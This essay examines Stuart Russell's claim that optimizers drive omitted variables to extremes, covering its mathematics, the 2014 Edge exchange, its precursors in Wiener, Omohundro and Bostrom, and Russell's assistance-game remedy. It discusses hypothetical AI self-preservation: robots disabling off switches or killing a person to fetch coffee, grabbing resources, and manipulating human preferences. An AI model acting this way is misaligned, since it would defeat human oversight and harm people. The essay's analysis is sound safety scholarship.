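# Stuart Russell's claim that optimizers push omitted variables to extreme values: its origin and reception

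## What the claim says and when it is true

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on artificial intelligence. He is one of the best-known academics to argue that highly capable AI systems could do great damage while working exactly as designed. He gave one reason for this worry in *Of myths and moonshine*, a short comment published on the website Edge.org in November 2014. If a machine searches for the best way to score well on a measure that covers only part of what its choices affect, he wrote, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values" (Russell, 2014). If people care about something the measure leaves out, he added, the result may be very bad for them.

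Writers on AI risk have quoted the sentence many times since, although Russell gave no proof or source for it. Its terms come from mathematical optimization, but he uses some of them in a sense that differs from their textbook meaning.

### Objectives, variables and constraints

To optimize is to pick the best from a range of choices. Rockafellar (2007), in *Fundamentals of Optimization*, describes it as maximizing or minimizing a function relative to a set, which often represents the choices open to someone in a given situation. The function is called the *objective*. The *variables* are the things to choose, and the *constraints* limit which combinations of values are possible. In a portfolio example from Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization*, the variables are the amounts invested in different assets, and the constraints include the total budget and a minimum return.

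The textbook section *Optimization* describes a larger case, the exam timetable of the University of British Columbia. In one term the university had to fit 1,700 course sections into 52 time slots and 274 rooms, for 30,000 students. Each section has one variable for its time and another for its room. Some rules are hard limits, such as the capacity of each room. The objective is a weighted total of nuisances to keep small, such as the number of students with back-to-back exams. Another nuisance is holding first-year exams in the last two days of the autumn term, because staff need time to mark the large ones before the holidays. If that item were removed, the objective would no longer penalize first-year exams on those two days. The markers' holidays would then be an *omitted variable*, a feature of the outcome that the objective does not depend on, however much the markers care about it.

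In Russell's sentence, n is the total number of variables, and the objective depends on k of them, where k is less than n. The omitted variables are the other n − k.

Russell calls the omitted variables "unconstrained", which may well confuse a reader trained in optimization. The word ordinarily means free of limits. *Optimization problems*, a textbook appendix that follows Boyd and Vandenberghe, uses "unconstrained problem" to mean one with no constraints. Russell means variables that the objective leaves out, whatever limits they are under. The difference matters because a variable with no limits has no end of its range for an optimizer to push it to, and because the claim works best when the omitted variable shares a limit with something in the objective, as the example below shows.

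In mathematics, "extreme values" usually means the maximum and minimum of a function, but Russell is talking about the values of the variables. The textbook chapter *Optimization and constraint* calls the highest output of the objective the *max* and the input that produces it the *argmax*. Russell's claim is about the argmax. An optimizer can take the objective to its extreme without taking the variables to theirs. *Mathematical Analysis Volume II* (2023) points out that a function can peak either inside the region of allowed choices or on its boundary. A peak inside may leave every variable in the middle of its range.

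### One example in four versions

Russell's comment contains no worked example, so the following one is invented. There are two variables, x and y, and each can take any value from 0 to 10. The objective depends only on x, so n is 2, k is 1, and y is the omitted variable. Whether the optimizer pushes y to an extreme value depends on how y is linked to x.

A program divides a reservoir's water between a farm, which gets x units, and a river, which keeps y units. The two draw on a shared budget, so x + y cannot exceed 10. If the objective is to make x as large as possible, the best choice is x = 10, which forces y to 0, and the river runs dry. The program has no aim of harming the river, but each unit left there is a unit the farm does not get. This is the situation Russell's sentence describes, with the omitted variable y pushed to the end of its range.

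The link between the two variables is a *coupling*, meaning that the value of y affects how large x can be, through a constraint or a causal effect. *Extensions of Fast-Lipschitz Optimization* (2013), a paper on a particular class of optimization problems, treats the same situation formally. Some variables, which the paper labels z, are missing from the objective, so the slope of the objective with respect to z is zero everywhere. But z can still matter, because the constraints may allow a variable in the objective to increase when z increases. The optimizer then pushes z up, whereas in the river example it pushed the omitted variable down.

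**No link.** Now let y be the brightness of a lamp in the pump house. The lamp has its own power supply and no effect on the water. The best x is still 10, whatever the value of y. This is *indifference*, meaning that y does not affect how well the program can meet its objective, so optimization does not push y toward any particular value.

The lamp's final brightness then depends on the search method. Gradient methods, as *Optimization* describes them, move each variable in proportion to its partial derivative, the slope of the objective along that variable with the others held fixed. That slope is zero for the lamp, so its brightness stays where it started. A method that picked at random among the equally good settings would land within one unit of 0 or 10 only a fifth of the time. But the simplex method, a classic procedure for linear problems, examines only the corners of the region of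 possible choices, as Williams (1994) notes in *Activity Analysis*. The best corners here are (10, 0) and (10, 10), so this method would leave the lamp either off or at full brightness.

The search method produced that extreme value, so it shouldn't count in Russell's favour. Anyone could turn the lamp to 5 afterwards without affecting the objective, whereas putting 5 units of water back into the river would leave the farm with 5 fewer units. In practice, a correction works against the objective under coupling but not under indifference.

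If the farm in the river example can use only 6 of the 10 units in the budget, the objective stops rising once x reaches 6, and any y from 0 to 4 is compatible with the best possible result. The coupling still rules out higher values of y, since 7 units in the river would leave the farm with only 3. But within the range from 0 to 4, the objective doesn't determine y, so the program might or might not drain the river.

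A bigger reservoir has much the same effect. With 16 units of water and x capped at 10, the river can keep any amount up to 6 units, even if more water would always benefit the farm.

Slack of this sort is easy to lose. Suppose that between 0 and 5 units of water leak away on the way to the farm, with all amounts equally likely, and that the objective is now the probability that the farm receives its 6 units. Sending 8 units succeeds with probability 2/5, and sending 10 succeeds with probability 4/5. The best choice is again x = 10, which leaves the river dry, because the objective no longer levels off at 6 even though the farm still needs only 6 units.

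Finally, harder optimization can keep an omitted variable away from its extremes, even when the objective is tightly coupled to that variable. For example, a program might choose y, the amount of water to put on a field, to maximize the harvest x, where x = 0.4 × y × (10 − y). Nothing grows without water, and the field floods at 10 units. The harvest is zero at both ends, 9.6 at y = 4 or y = 6, and peaks at 10 when y = 5. The objective includes only x, but x depends on y, so the optimizer sets y to 5, the exact centre of its range.

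Five units could still be extreme in the sense of being far from the usual amount, for example if the farmers had always used 1 unit. Some writers on AI risk do mean this by "extreme values". It is a legitimate worry, but it is a different claim, and it needs a baseline for what is usual.

### What the claim needs

The river ran dry because two conditions both held. The coupling favoured moving y in one direction all the way to the end of its range, and the objective kept rising as long as x did. The lamp and field examples lack the first condition, and the farm that can use only 6 units lacks the second.

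*Monotone Subsystem Decomposition for Efficient Multi-Objective Robot Design* (2025) calls a property of a variable monotone if increasing its value never decreases the value of the function. This is close to the condition Russell's claim needs, but it is too weak because it allows the function to stay flat over long stretches. The farm with a use for only 6 units of water meets it, since extra water never lowers the score. Russell's claim requires each further increase to bring some gain.

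An exact optimizer acts on any difference, however small. If the lamp shares the pump's power supply, so that each unit of brightness lowers the greatest possible x by 0.001, the single best choice is to leave the lamp off, even though this yields only a hundredth of a unit more water than full brightness. Such dependence seems the most likely source of support for Russell's claim. Machines, farms and rivers draw on the same energy, land and time, so complete independence is probably rare.

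*(Correction: the last sentence above has a garbled opening. It should begin "This is probably the best support for Russell's claim: machines, farms and rivers draw on the same energy, land and time".)*

Real search methods are seldom exact, however. A gradient method with a step size of 0.1 that started with the lamp at 5 would need 50,000 steps to turn it off. A program that stopped once it came within one per cent of the best result would not need to change the lamp. So the claim applies more strongly the harder a system optimizes.

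Couplings can also oppose each other. Suppose the river cools the farm's pumps, so that x cannot exceed 4 + y, and the budget of 10 still applies. Draining the river would now limit x to 4. The best choice is x = 7 and y = 3, where the two limits meet. Every relation here is linear and the solution is at a corner of the region of possible choices, yet 3 of the river's 10 units remain.

The second half of Russell's sentence, about undesirable results, applies only if people care about the omitted variable and the optimizer pushes it in a direction they don't want. If y measured sewage in the river, everyone would be happy with y = 0. Harm also doesn't require an extreme value. A neighbour's cellar might flood when the field gets 5 units of water, which is the middle of the range.

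Russell did not say which class of problems he meant by "often", so we can't calculate how often his claim holds. Some counting is possible for linear problems. Suppose there are 1,000 variables, each with its own upper and lower limit, and 20 further limits that they share. A corner of the region of possible choices is a point where at least 1,000 of these limits hold exactly. At most 20 of them can be shared ones, so at least 980 variables must sit at an end of their range. At least one best choice is always a corner, so if there is only one best choice, it is a corner. This supports Russell's claim fairly strongly, but the count no longer applies where returns diminish or reverse, as they do on the field. A later theorem from Russell's research centre replaces "often" with explicit assumptions, and critics have objected that his sentence conflates indifference with coupling.

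## The 2014 comment on Edge.org

Russell wrote the sentence in an online discussion on Edge.org, which publishes essays and conversations by scientists. In November 2014 Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and musician, visited the site's editor, John Brockman. Lanier had been thinking about news reports of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking warning about AI, and he talked for an hour without interruption. Brockman published the talk on 14 November and invited comments of up to 500 words. The page lists eighteen respondents, and Russell is the seventeenth.

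### Lanier's case

Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014) criticizes the mythology around AI, meaning the belief that engineers are creating a new form of life that will surpass people and take over from them. It does not attack the techniques of AI. Lanier called the field wonderful, and he had been chief scientist of a company that Google bought for its face recognition work.

He argued that the belief does harm whether or not anyone ever builds such a thing. Researchers promise too much, and every few years the disappointment wrecks funding and careers. People defer to recommendation software, although they can't tell what they would have chosen without it. The belief also hides a great deal of human work. Translation software needs fresh examples every day from millions of human translators, and a company can more easily avoid paying them when it presents the software as a freestanding intelligence.

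Lanier then considered whether AI might destroy civilization, using a thought experiment about cheap assassination drones that anyone can make on a 3-D printer. The drones are sent out to kill people at random, either by teenagers or terrorists or by an AI system. Lanier thought it made little difference which, because the danger lies in the *actuator*, the device through which a controller acts on the physical world. With enough drones, even a random process could do the damage. He concluded that society should work out how to control the drones, and that worrying about the algorithm is a distraction. He added that no algorithm at the time was good enough to run them.

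This is persuasive about drones, which are a special case because a device built to kill does harm under almost any controller. The reservoir gates in the earlier example are harmless or harmful depending on how someone sets them. If a random process split the ten units of water between farm and river, the river would get less than one unit only a tenth of the time. The program that maximizes the farm's share always leaves the river with nothing. The actuator is the same in both cases, so the harm comes from the choice of setting.

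The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the risks of advanced AI, made a cruder objection at the time. Its *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* likens Lanier's claim to the idea that humans rule the planet because of their actuators rather than their intelligence. Lanier could accept this objection and still be right that limits on actuators reduce the damage any controller can do. His complaints about funding, recommendations and translators' pay don't depend on this point, and none of them conflicts with Russell's reply.

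### Russell's reply

*Of myths and moonshine* runs to about 650 words, well over Brockman's limit. It opens on 11 September 1933, when Ernest Rutherford, then a world authority on radioactivity, dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "the merest moonshine". The next day, while crossing a road in London, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons. In March 1939 Szilard demonstrated that neutrons could split uranium, and he later wrote that he had gone home that night with little doubt that the world was headed for grief.

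Russell told this story in response to Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had also replied to Lanier. Brooks had suggested that the breakthroughs AI still needed might be centuries away, and Russell answered that the gap may sometimes be a matter of hours. The story shows that an expert's confident denial can fail quickly, but it is a single, well-chosen case. The gap of hours was also only between Rutherford's statement and Szilard's idea, and the experiment came five and a half years after that.

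Russell then conceded that none of this proves AI will end the world, but wrote that "there is no need for a proof, just a convincing argument" that the possibility is more than infinitesimal. He didn't present the sentence about variables as a theorem, so it would be unfair to fault him for not proving it. "More than infinitesimal" is a very low threshold, though, and by the end of the comment he wanted the whole field to change its goals, which surely calls for a higher one.

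Russell agreed with Lanier's side that many arguments for worry are bad, especially those that simply extrapolate Moore's law (the long-running growth in the number of components on a chip) or expect machines to become conscious and turn evil. He complained that many of the other contributors had addressed only these arguments and ignored better ones by Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford.

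AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* (2017) reproduces the core of the comment. Russell wrote that the concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". He defined quality using a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. A decision is better if the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is higher. Presumably a human designer supplies the function.

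By this definition a decision can be of the highest quality and still be terrible for everyone, because quality measures success by the function and not the merit of the function. Russell listed two reasons for concern:

1. The utility function may not match human values perfectly, and human values are very hard to pin down.
2. Any sufficiently capable system will prefer to go on existing and to gather computing power and other physical resources, because these help it with whatever task it has.

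The sentence about variables follows directly after the second point, without a number of its own.

### The sentence phrase by phrase

Russell begins with "A system that is optimizing a function of n variables", which covers any optimizer, from a timetabling program to a superhuman planner. He continues, "where the objective depends on a subset of size k<n". Read strictly, this is slightly odd, because the function and the objective are presumably the same thing, and most people would call a function that depends on k variables a function of k variables. He most likely means that the system's choices fix the values of all n variables.

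Russell writes that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". "Often" allows for exceptions, and "set" suggests that the system has some control over these variables, either directly or through its other choices.

Russell states the rest conditionally. He writes that "if one of those unconstrained variables is actually something we care about", then "the solution found may be highly undesirable". So he asserts a frequent tendency toward extremes, but harm only as a possibility, and only where people value what the objective leaves out. Because of the words "often", "if" and "may", his claim is much weaker than the claim that optimizers ruin whatever their objectives omit, though readers could easily mistake one for the other.

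Russell illustrates the claim with the old stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". He does not give a proof.

The stories fit the second half of his sentence well. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, without exempting his food. They fit the first half less well, because Midas's touch follows a fixed rule, and nobody in the story searches possible arrangements of the world for the one with the most gold. The sorcerer's apprentice is closer, since the water in the house keeps rising as the enchanted broom fetches more, but the trouble there is that the boy can't stop the broom. None of the stories explains why optimization in particular should drive omitted variables to extremes.

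Russell adds that a highly capable decision maker could have an irreversible impact on humanity, especially if the Internet connects it to billions of screens and most of our infrastructure. This is the closest he comes to answering Lanier on actuators, and his point seems to be that they already exist.

Russell saw the problem as part of mainstream research, because the field had always aimed at better decisions, whatever the utility function. He thought regulating basic research was neither feasible nor sensible. He ended the comment by proposing instead that researchers build intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values" and treat this as an ordinary part of AI, much as nuclear fusion researchers treat containment. He wanted AI to be proven safe, although he had declined to prove that it was dangerous. Holding the two claims to different standards is defensible if the possible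 loss is large enough, but he didn't argue for doing so.

### Whether the resource argument supplies the coupling

Russell doesn't explain why a system would change variables that don't affect its score. As the lamp with its own power supply showed, it needn't, unless those variables are coupled to ones that do. His second numbered point could provide that coupling. If a capable system can nearly always do its task better with more energy, matter and computing power, then anything else that uses them, including forests, cities and rivers, takes resources the system could use, like the water that the farm could have had.

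The same point would explain why the push goes in a direction people dislike. The system takes resources away from other things, many of which people depend on. MIRI's post describes a machine that Russell could have used as an example, whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It would do best to turn all available resources into computers, and people would be both a source of materials and a possible threat to the calculation. In Russell's terms, k is 1 and nearly everything else in the world is an omitted variable.

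This reading makes the sentence much more plausible, but Russell doesn't state it. There is no "therefore" between the second point and the sentence. It is at least as natural to read the sentence as an expansion of the first point, with omission as one way in which a utility function can fail to match human values. (It isn't the only way. A function could cover everything people care about and give some of it the wrong weight.)

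The two claims also differ in scope. Russell limits the point about resources to "sufficiently capable" systems, whereas the sentence about variables applies to any system that optimizes. A timetabling program doesn't acquire computers or defend itself, so if it pushes an omitted variable to an extreme, the coupling must come from the rooms, hours and staff already in the problem. The resource argument can therefore support the sentence for very capable systems, but whether it holds for ordinary ones depends on the constraints in each case.

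### When the comment appeared

The usual date for Russell's comment, 14 November 2014, is probably wrong. At least one online bibliography gives it, but it is the date of Lanier's essay. Russell can hardly have replied that day, since he answers Brooks, borrows a phrase from another respondent, Nathan Myhrvold, and remarks on what many of the contributors had argued.

MIRI's post is better evidence of the date. Published on 18 November, it discusses several of the respondents but mentions Russell only in an undated update at the end, which says he "has now added" a reply. In the last week of November, readers of an online forum were discussing the reply as a new response to an article from earlier that month. Russell's comment therefore most likely appeared between 18 and 30 November.

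Besides mixing up the dates, the same bibliography gives Russell's comment a computer-generated abstract that mostly summarizes Lanier. Anyone who relied on it would conclude that Russell thought the main problem with AI was the mythology around it, which is the view he was arguing against. The abstract also presents his own proposal, provable alignment with human values, as a consensus of the contributors.

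### Wiener's bottle factory

Two of Russell's three stories, all but Midas, have counterparts in a much older warning by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener gave the warning in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959 and published it in *Science* the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) retells the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" and the tale of the fisherman and the genie from the *Arabian Nights* as examples of magic that carries out requests literally. The genie is an odd choice, since the danger comes from his vow to kill the fisherman and not from a badly worded wish.

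Wiener also gave examples without magic, and one of them fits Russell's sentence very closely. A bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, and its owner is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The objective counts bottles made and omits unsold stock. Once customers have bought all they want, each further bottle adds to both output and unsold stock, so the omitted variable moves toward an extreme for as long as the factory runs.

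His other example is a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. Wiener thought that if the rules for winning the game don't match what the country really wants, the machine could well find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices national survival.

Wiener's warning applied to machines so fast, and with effects so hard to reverse, that people could not step in before the damage was done. In such cases, he wrote, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The bottle factory ruins its owner only because he finds out too late. If he had checked the warehouse every week, he could have stopped production in time. Russell's remark about irreversible impact touches on this condition, but his sentence about variables does not include it.

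It is unclear whether Russell took any of this from Wiener. The Edge comment doesn't name Wiener, and the fables are widely known, so the overlap isn't much evidence either way.

### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro's influence is clearer, because Russell names him. Omohundro (2008) began *The Basic AI Drives* by asking what harm could come from a robot that plays chess. He answered that, without special precautions, it would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

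The reasoning starts from a system that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. A chess robot can't win games if someone switches it off, so it will act to stay on. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, so it will also try to get more of them. Omohundro (2009) set out this reasoning more briefly in *AGI-08 Talk*. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), from Omohundro's own website, adds that the robot would benefit from money for chess books and tutors.

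Russell's second numbered point is this argument in one sentence. Omohundro's talk also comes close to the claim about omitted variables, though he didn't put it in terms of variables. He said that such a system doesn't "particularly a priori care about who you hurt" in getting resources. Other people's welfare is missing from the robot's objective, but it depends on resources that the robot can use. Russell's sentence about omitted variables includes the omission but not this dependence.

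*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) disputes the chess robot example. It argues that a program's goals have meaning only within its *search space*, the set of options its designers gave it to choose from. A chess program's options are chess moves, so on this view, supposing that more computing power would lead it to look for money or electricity misunderstands what it means for the program to have a goal.

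The critic's argument seems right about ordinary chess programs, and it is a fair warning against assuming that every optimizer is a schemer, but it is a weaker objection to Russell's sentence. The program that runs the reservoir might choose only the farm's share of the water, with no variable for the river in its search space. The river would still run dry because the water it needed went to the fields. A system can ruin things it cannot represent, as long as its permitted choices affect them. The critic also anticipates the reply that designers may extend the search space to the outside world, and his argument becomes less reassuring the more of the world they include.

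### Bostrom's perverse instantiation

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out a few months before the Edge exchange, and Brockman's introduction to Lanier's essay mentioned it as one reason the subject was back in the news. The book's eighth chapter describes what Bostrom calls malignant failures, in which a machine far more capable than people fails so badly that humanity doesn't get a second try. A summary that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies published in August 2014 lists his three categories as perverse instantiation, infrastructure profusion and mind crime.

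*Perverse instantiation* is the best known of these. Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won’t Kill Us* explains it as an AI satisfying its final goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who defined that goal. For instance, an AI asked to make a person smile might manipulate the nerves in the person's face.

This is close to Russell's line about getting what you ask for and not what you want, and may well be the source of that line's emphasis. But it differs slightly from his claim about variables. The problem with the forced smile is that the machine reached the stated goal in a way nobody had in mind. The person's happiness is an omitted variable, but the machine needn't push it to an extreme. It may leave happiness unchanged and act directly on the facial muscles.

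Infrastructure profusion, in which a system turns more and more of the world into equipment for pursuing its goal, is a better match. The goal may be modest and the machine may pursue it exactly as its designers meant, but the equipment does damage by displacing other things. This is again Omohundro's point about resources, on a larger scale.

### Earlier versions by Russell

Russell has described AI as both an opportunity and a threat since the 1990s, according to Air Mail's 2026 profile *The View from Here*. The 2014 Edge comment seems to be the earliest known version of the sentence, although he may have tried it out in lectures before then.

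If the wording was his own, Russell's contribution was to turn an idea that others had presented through stories and particular machines into a general claim about optimization. He also dropped their conditions. Wiener was worried about machines too fast to stop, Omohundro about powerful systems that improve themselves, and Bostrom about superintelligence. Russell's claim covers any optimizer with an incomplete objective, so a lamp with its own power supply counts against his claim but not theirs.

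## Russell's later versions and Human Compatible

After 2014 Russell kept warning about machines with incomplete objectives, but often without the sentence about extreme values. It does not appear in slides from his 2017 and 2019 talks or in his 2022 essay. He repeated the claim in June 2020, in a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, and gave the reason for it, which he had left out of the Edge comment. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes a way to avoid the problem.

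### How the wording changed

In 2016 Russell was still telling the story of King Midas. Conn (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, quoted him describing a robot that "has some objective and pursues it brilliantly to the destruction of mankind". He called getting exactly what you asked for instead of what you wanted the *King Midas problem*. Conn added the example of a robot that cooks the cat because someone asked it for a tasty, high-protein dinner but forgot to buy meat.

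The cat is a better example of an omitted variable than anything in the Midas story. The request doesn't mention the cat, and with no meat in the house, sparing it means less protein in the dinner. If there had been a chicken in the fridge, the robot could probably have met the request and left the cat alone.

In *Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of slides from 2017, Russell described the danger as AI systems that are "incredibly good at achieving something other than what we really want". He then turned to Omohundro's argument about self-preservation and resource acquisition, and wrote that, given misaligned values, these tendencies "lead to obvious problems". In his 2014 Edge comment, he had put the two ideas next to each other without saying how they were related. In the slides, the resource argument explains why a gap in the objective does damage. This supports reading the Edge comment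 the same way, although it can't settle what he meant in 2014.

*Human Compatible* came out in October 2019. In an article adapted from one of its chapters, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell wrote that we are "unable to specify the objective completely and correctly". The article doesn't use the n and k of the 2014 sentence or mention extreme values. Its closest passage to that sentence is a reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Russell had also answered on Edge. Russell argued that if a machine's best plan for reaching our goals causes problems for us, those problems must involve things we value that were "omitted from the goals". (This doesn't quite follow, since the goals might include those things but give them too little weight.) The argument starts from a plan that is already harmful, so it doesn't explain why optimization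 would tend to produce one.

Russell supplied that explanation in 2020, in a conversation with Pinker published by the Future of Life Institute as *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI*. He said that any list of objectives will leave out many things people care about, and that an optimizer will exploit the gaps. Under "fairly general algebraic conditions", he said, it "typically" pushes the omitted variables to extremes because this "gives you better optimization" of the things on the list.

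"Typically" is stronger than the "often" of 2014, and "fairly general algebraic conditions" suggests a mathematical result, but Russell didn't say what the conditions were. The reason he gave is more useful, and amounts to coupling, where the optimizer changes an omitted variable because doing so improves the variables in its objective. That reason excludes the lamp with its own power supply, since changing the lamp's brightness improves nothing. The claim is still too broad, because a farm that can use only 6 of a river's 10 units of water gains nothing from draining the river completely.

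Russell's example in this conversation was the colour of the sky. He said nobody would think to put it on a list of human values, because nobody is debating whether to make the sky orange with pink stripes, yet many people would be very upset if someone did. This is a very good example of omission but a weaker example of the push to extremes, because Russell didn't say what the optimizer would gain from an orange sky. One could imagine a link, such as a machine that sprays particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet and changes the sky's colour as a side effect. Even then, orange isn't at the end of any obvious range, and is extreme only in being far from what we are used to.

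*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) also omits the sentence. Russell instead claims that there is "very little chance that we can specify our objectives completely and correctly" in the real world. He illustrates this with the example of people who get three wishes from a genie and use the third to undo the first two. He also predicts a far worse result than in 2014, when he wrote that a solution "may be highly undesirable". He now calls a future in which machines take control "almost inevitable" if AI development stays on its present lines.

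Incomplete objectives alone can't support such a strong conclusion. When the reservoir in the earlier example held 16 units and the farm could take only 10, the river could keep up to 6, although the objective never mentioned it. Russell needs some reason to expect that a machine will use up whatever is left over. He gave one in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, another essay written after the book, where he said that a sufficiently capable machine will acquire physical and computing resources and defend itself against interference. This is Omohundro's argument again, and it too applies only to very capable machines.

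### The standard model and its replacement

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the *standard model*. People supply a fixed objective, and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. A route planner looks for the best route to a destination, and a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Russell pointed out that other fields work the same way. Control theorists minimize cost functions, statisticians minimize expected losses, and economists maximize utility or welfare. He told Pinker that he bore some responsibility for the standard model because the first three editions of his textbook had taught it.

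Given the claim about omitted variables, one might try to fix the standard model by writing a longer objective. Russell thought this would reduce the risk but would never remove it. Even with a thousand terms in the objective, he told Pinker, there are probably a million more that we should have included and didn't think of. He therefore proposed to change what the machine takes its objective to be. *Human Compatible* sets out three principles, which Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020) compared to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics:

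1. The machine has a single objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. What it learns about them comes ultimately from human behaviour.

The second principle lets a machine question its objective. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe* (2020), Russell observed that many reinforcement learning systems don't contain a representation of their objective. The reward signal shapes them from outside during training, so they cannot consider whether the objective might be wrong. Under the three principles, an instruction is evidence about what someone wants, and the machine can weigh it against other evidence. Russell told Conn that such a robot would have asked Midas whether "everything" really included his food, drink and relatives.

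The formal version is an *assistance game* between a human and a robot. Both try to maximize the same payoff, but only the human knows what it is. The robot starts with a probability for each payoff the human might have and revises these probabilities as it watches the human act.

Uncertainty alone doesn't protect omitted variables, as the reservoir example shows. There are 10 units of water to divide. Suppose people value each unit on the farm at 1, and each unit in the river at either 0 or 3, with equal probability. A program that can't find out which will use the average, 1.5, and leave all the water in the river. The farm then gets nothing, so uncertainty has only moved the program from one extreme to the other.

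The result is different if the program can ask. Half the time it will learn that the river water is worth nothing and send all 10 units to the farm, for a total value of 10. The other half of the time it will leave them in the river, for a value of 30. The average is 20, compared with 15 if it doesn't ask, so asking is worthwhile as long as it reduces the total value by less than 5. Russell wrote in 2022 that uncertainty that nothing can resolve averages out to a single definite objective, and the machine behaves as though it had been given that objective. So the new model differs from the old one only where the machine can keep learning what people want.

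A second set of slides by Russell, *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019), gives a small example of such learning. A person values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51 cents. The robot doesn't know this and considers every split of a dollar between the two equally likely. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

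If the game ended after the person's turn, their best choice would be to make two staples, worth $1.02. But the robot would conclude that the person prefers staples and make 90 more, for a total of $46.92. If the person makes one of each, worth $1.00, the robot infers that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00. A standard-model robot told to maximize paperclips would make 90 paperclips and no staples, which the person values at only $44.10. Staples are the variable omitted from that robot's objective. The robot in the game still makes staples because it treats the person's behaviour as information about their preferences.

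### Why leave things alone?

A machine can't ask about everything, and people wouldn't think to tell it about some things, such as the sky. In the same slides, Russell described a second kind of protection, using the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. The instruction suggests that coffee is worth more to the person than the robot would otherwise have assumed, other things being equal. The robot may have no idea what the other things in the house are worth, but this "doesn't matter as long as the robot leaves them unchanged".

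Suppose the person's total utility is the value of the coffee plus some unknown value for the state of the rest of the house. If two plans leave the rest of the house as it is, the unknown value is the same for both, so the robot can compare the plans without knowing it. A plan that rearranges the kitchen raises or lowers the unknown value.

An arbitrary change might be an improvement, but Russell argues that it is more likely to do harm than good, because people have been acting on their preferences for a long time and the present state of the world reflects them. The furniture is probably where it is because someone wanted it there. A robot can therefore learn something about people's preferences just by looking at the room. In his 2022 essay, Russell called the resulting behaviour "minimally invasive".

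Russell qualified the argument with "usually" and "roughly", and both qualifications are necessary because it works best for things that people could have changed but chose not to. His best example of an omitted variable, the colour of the sky, is therefore one of the hardest cases for this part of his remedy. Nobody chose the sky's colour, so its being blue is poor evidence that anyone wants it blue, and the machine would have to learn this from other behaviour, such as what people write and paint.

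The machine also cannot leave things alone when its task requires a change. If all 10 units of water are in use and the farm needs 4 more, those 4 must come from another use, so the machine must either ask or judge what the river is worth.

Russell claimed a similar benefit for the off switch. Like Omohundro's chess robot, a robot with a fixed objective has an incentive to disable the switch. A robot that is unsure of the objective can treat a person's decision to switch it off as evidence that its plan was bad. In the 2019 slides, such a robot has a "positive incentive" to allow this. In the later essays the incentive is "non-negative", a more cautious claim because the incentive could be zero. The essays also attach "certain assumptions" to the theorem that the robot's help never leaves people worse off on average.

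The proposal has its own gap, which Russell raised with Pinker. People's preferences change, and it might be easier for a machine built to satisfy those preferences to alter them than to meet them. Almost anything the machine does will affect them, so a rule against all influence wouldn't work. Russell said that nobody yet knew how to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable influence.

### The exchange with LeCun

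In September 2019 Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who then led AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published a short article titled "Don't Fear the Terminator". They argued that people overestimate the danger of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Russell and others responded in the comments on LeCun's Facebook page, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) reproduces the discussion.

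Russell described a toy model in which a robot earns a reward only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation" and said it required no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

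He offered it as an argument about self-preservation, but it is also a clear case of an omitted variable. The objective leaves out the person's survival, which is linked to the coffee through the off switch. If the chance of being switched off is one in a thousand, pressing the button raises the probability of coffee from 0.999 to 1, and nothing in the objective counts against pressing it. An exact optimizer acts on that difference, just as it would turn off a lamp that used a little of the pump's power.

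Zador objected that killing people is a solution but not a natural or likely one, and compared it to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638. This is a good analogy for indifference, where many settings satisfy the objective equally well. But it doesn't fit Russell's model, in which pressing the button gives a strictly better chance of coffee. Even for indifference, the analogy isn't very reassuring. If X and Y can be any whole numbers from −1,000 to 1,000, only 5 of the equation's 1,997 solutions use no negative numbers, and people prefer 2 and 2 for reasons that aren't in the equation.

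Zador's stronger point was that attacking people would be risky for a robot because they might retaliate. Adding retaliation to the model would introduce a second coupling that works against the first, and the best plan might well be to leave the person alone. Russell could fairly reply that his model didn't include retaliation, but a toy model with one person and one button proves only that the behaviour is possible, not how common it would be in the world.

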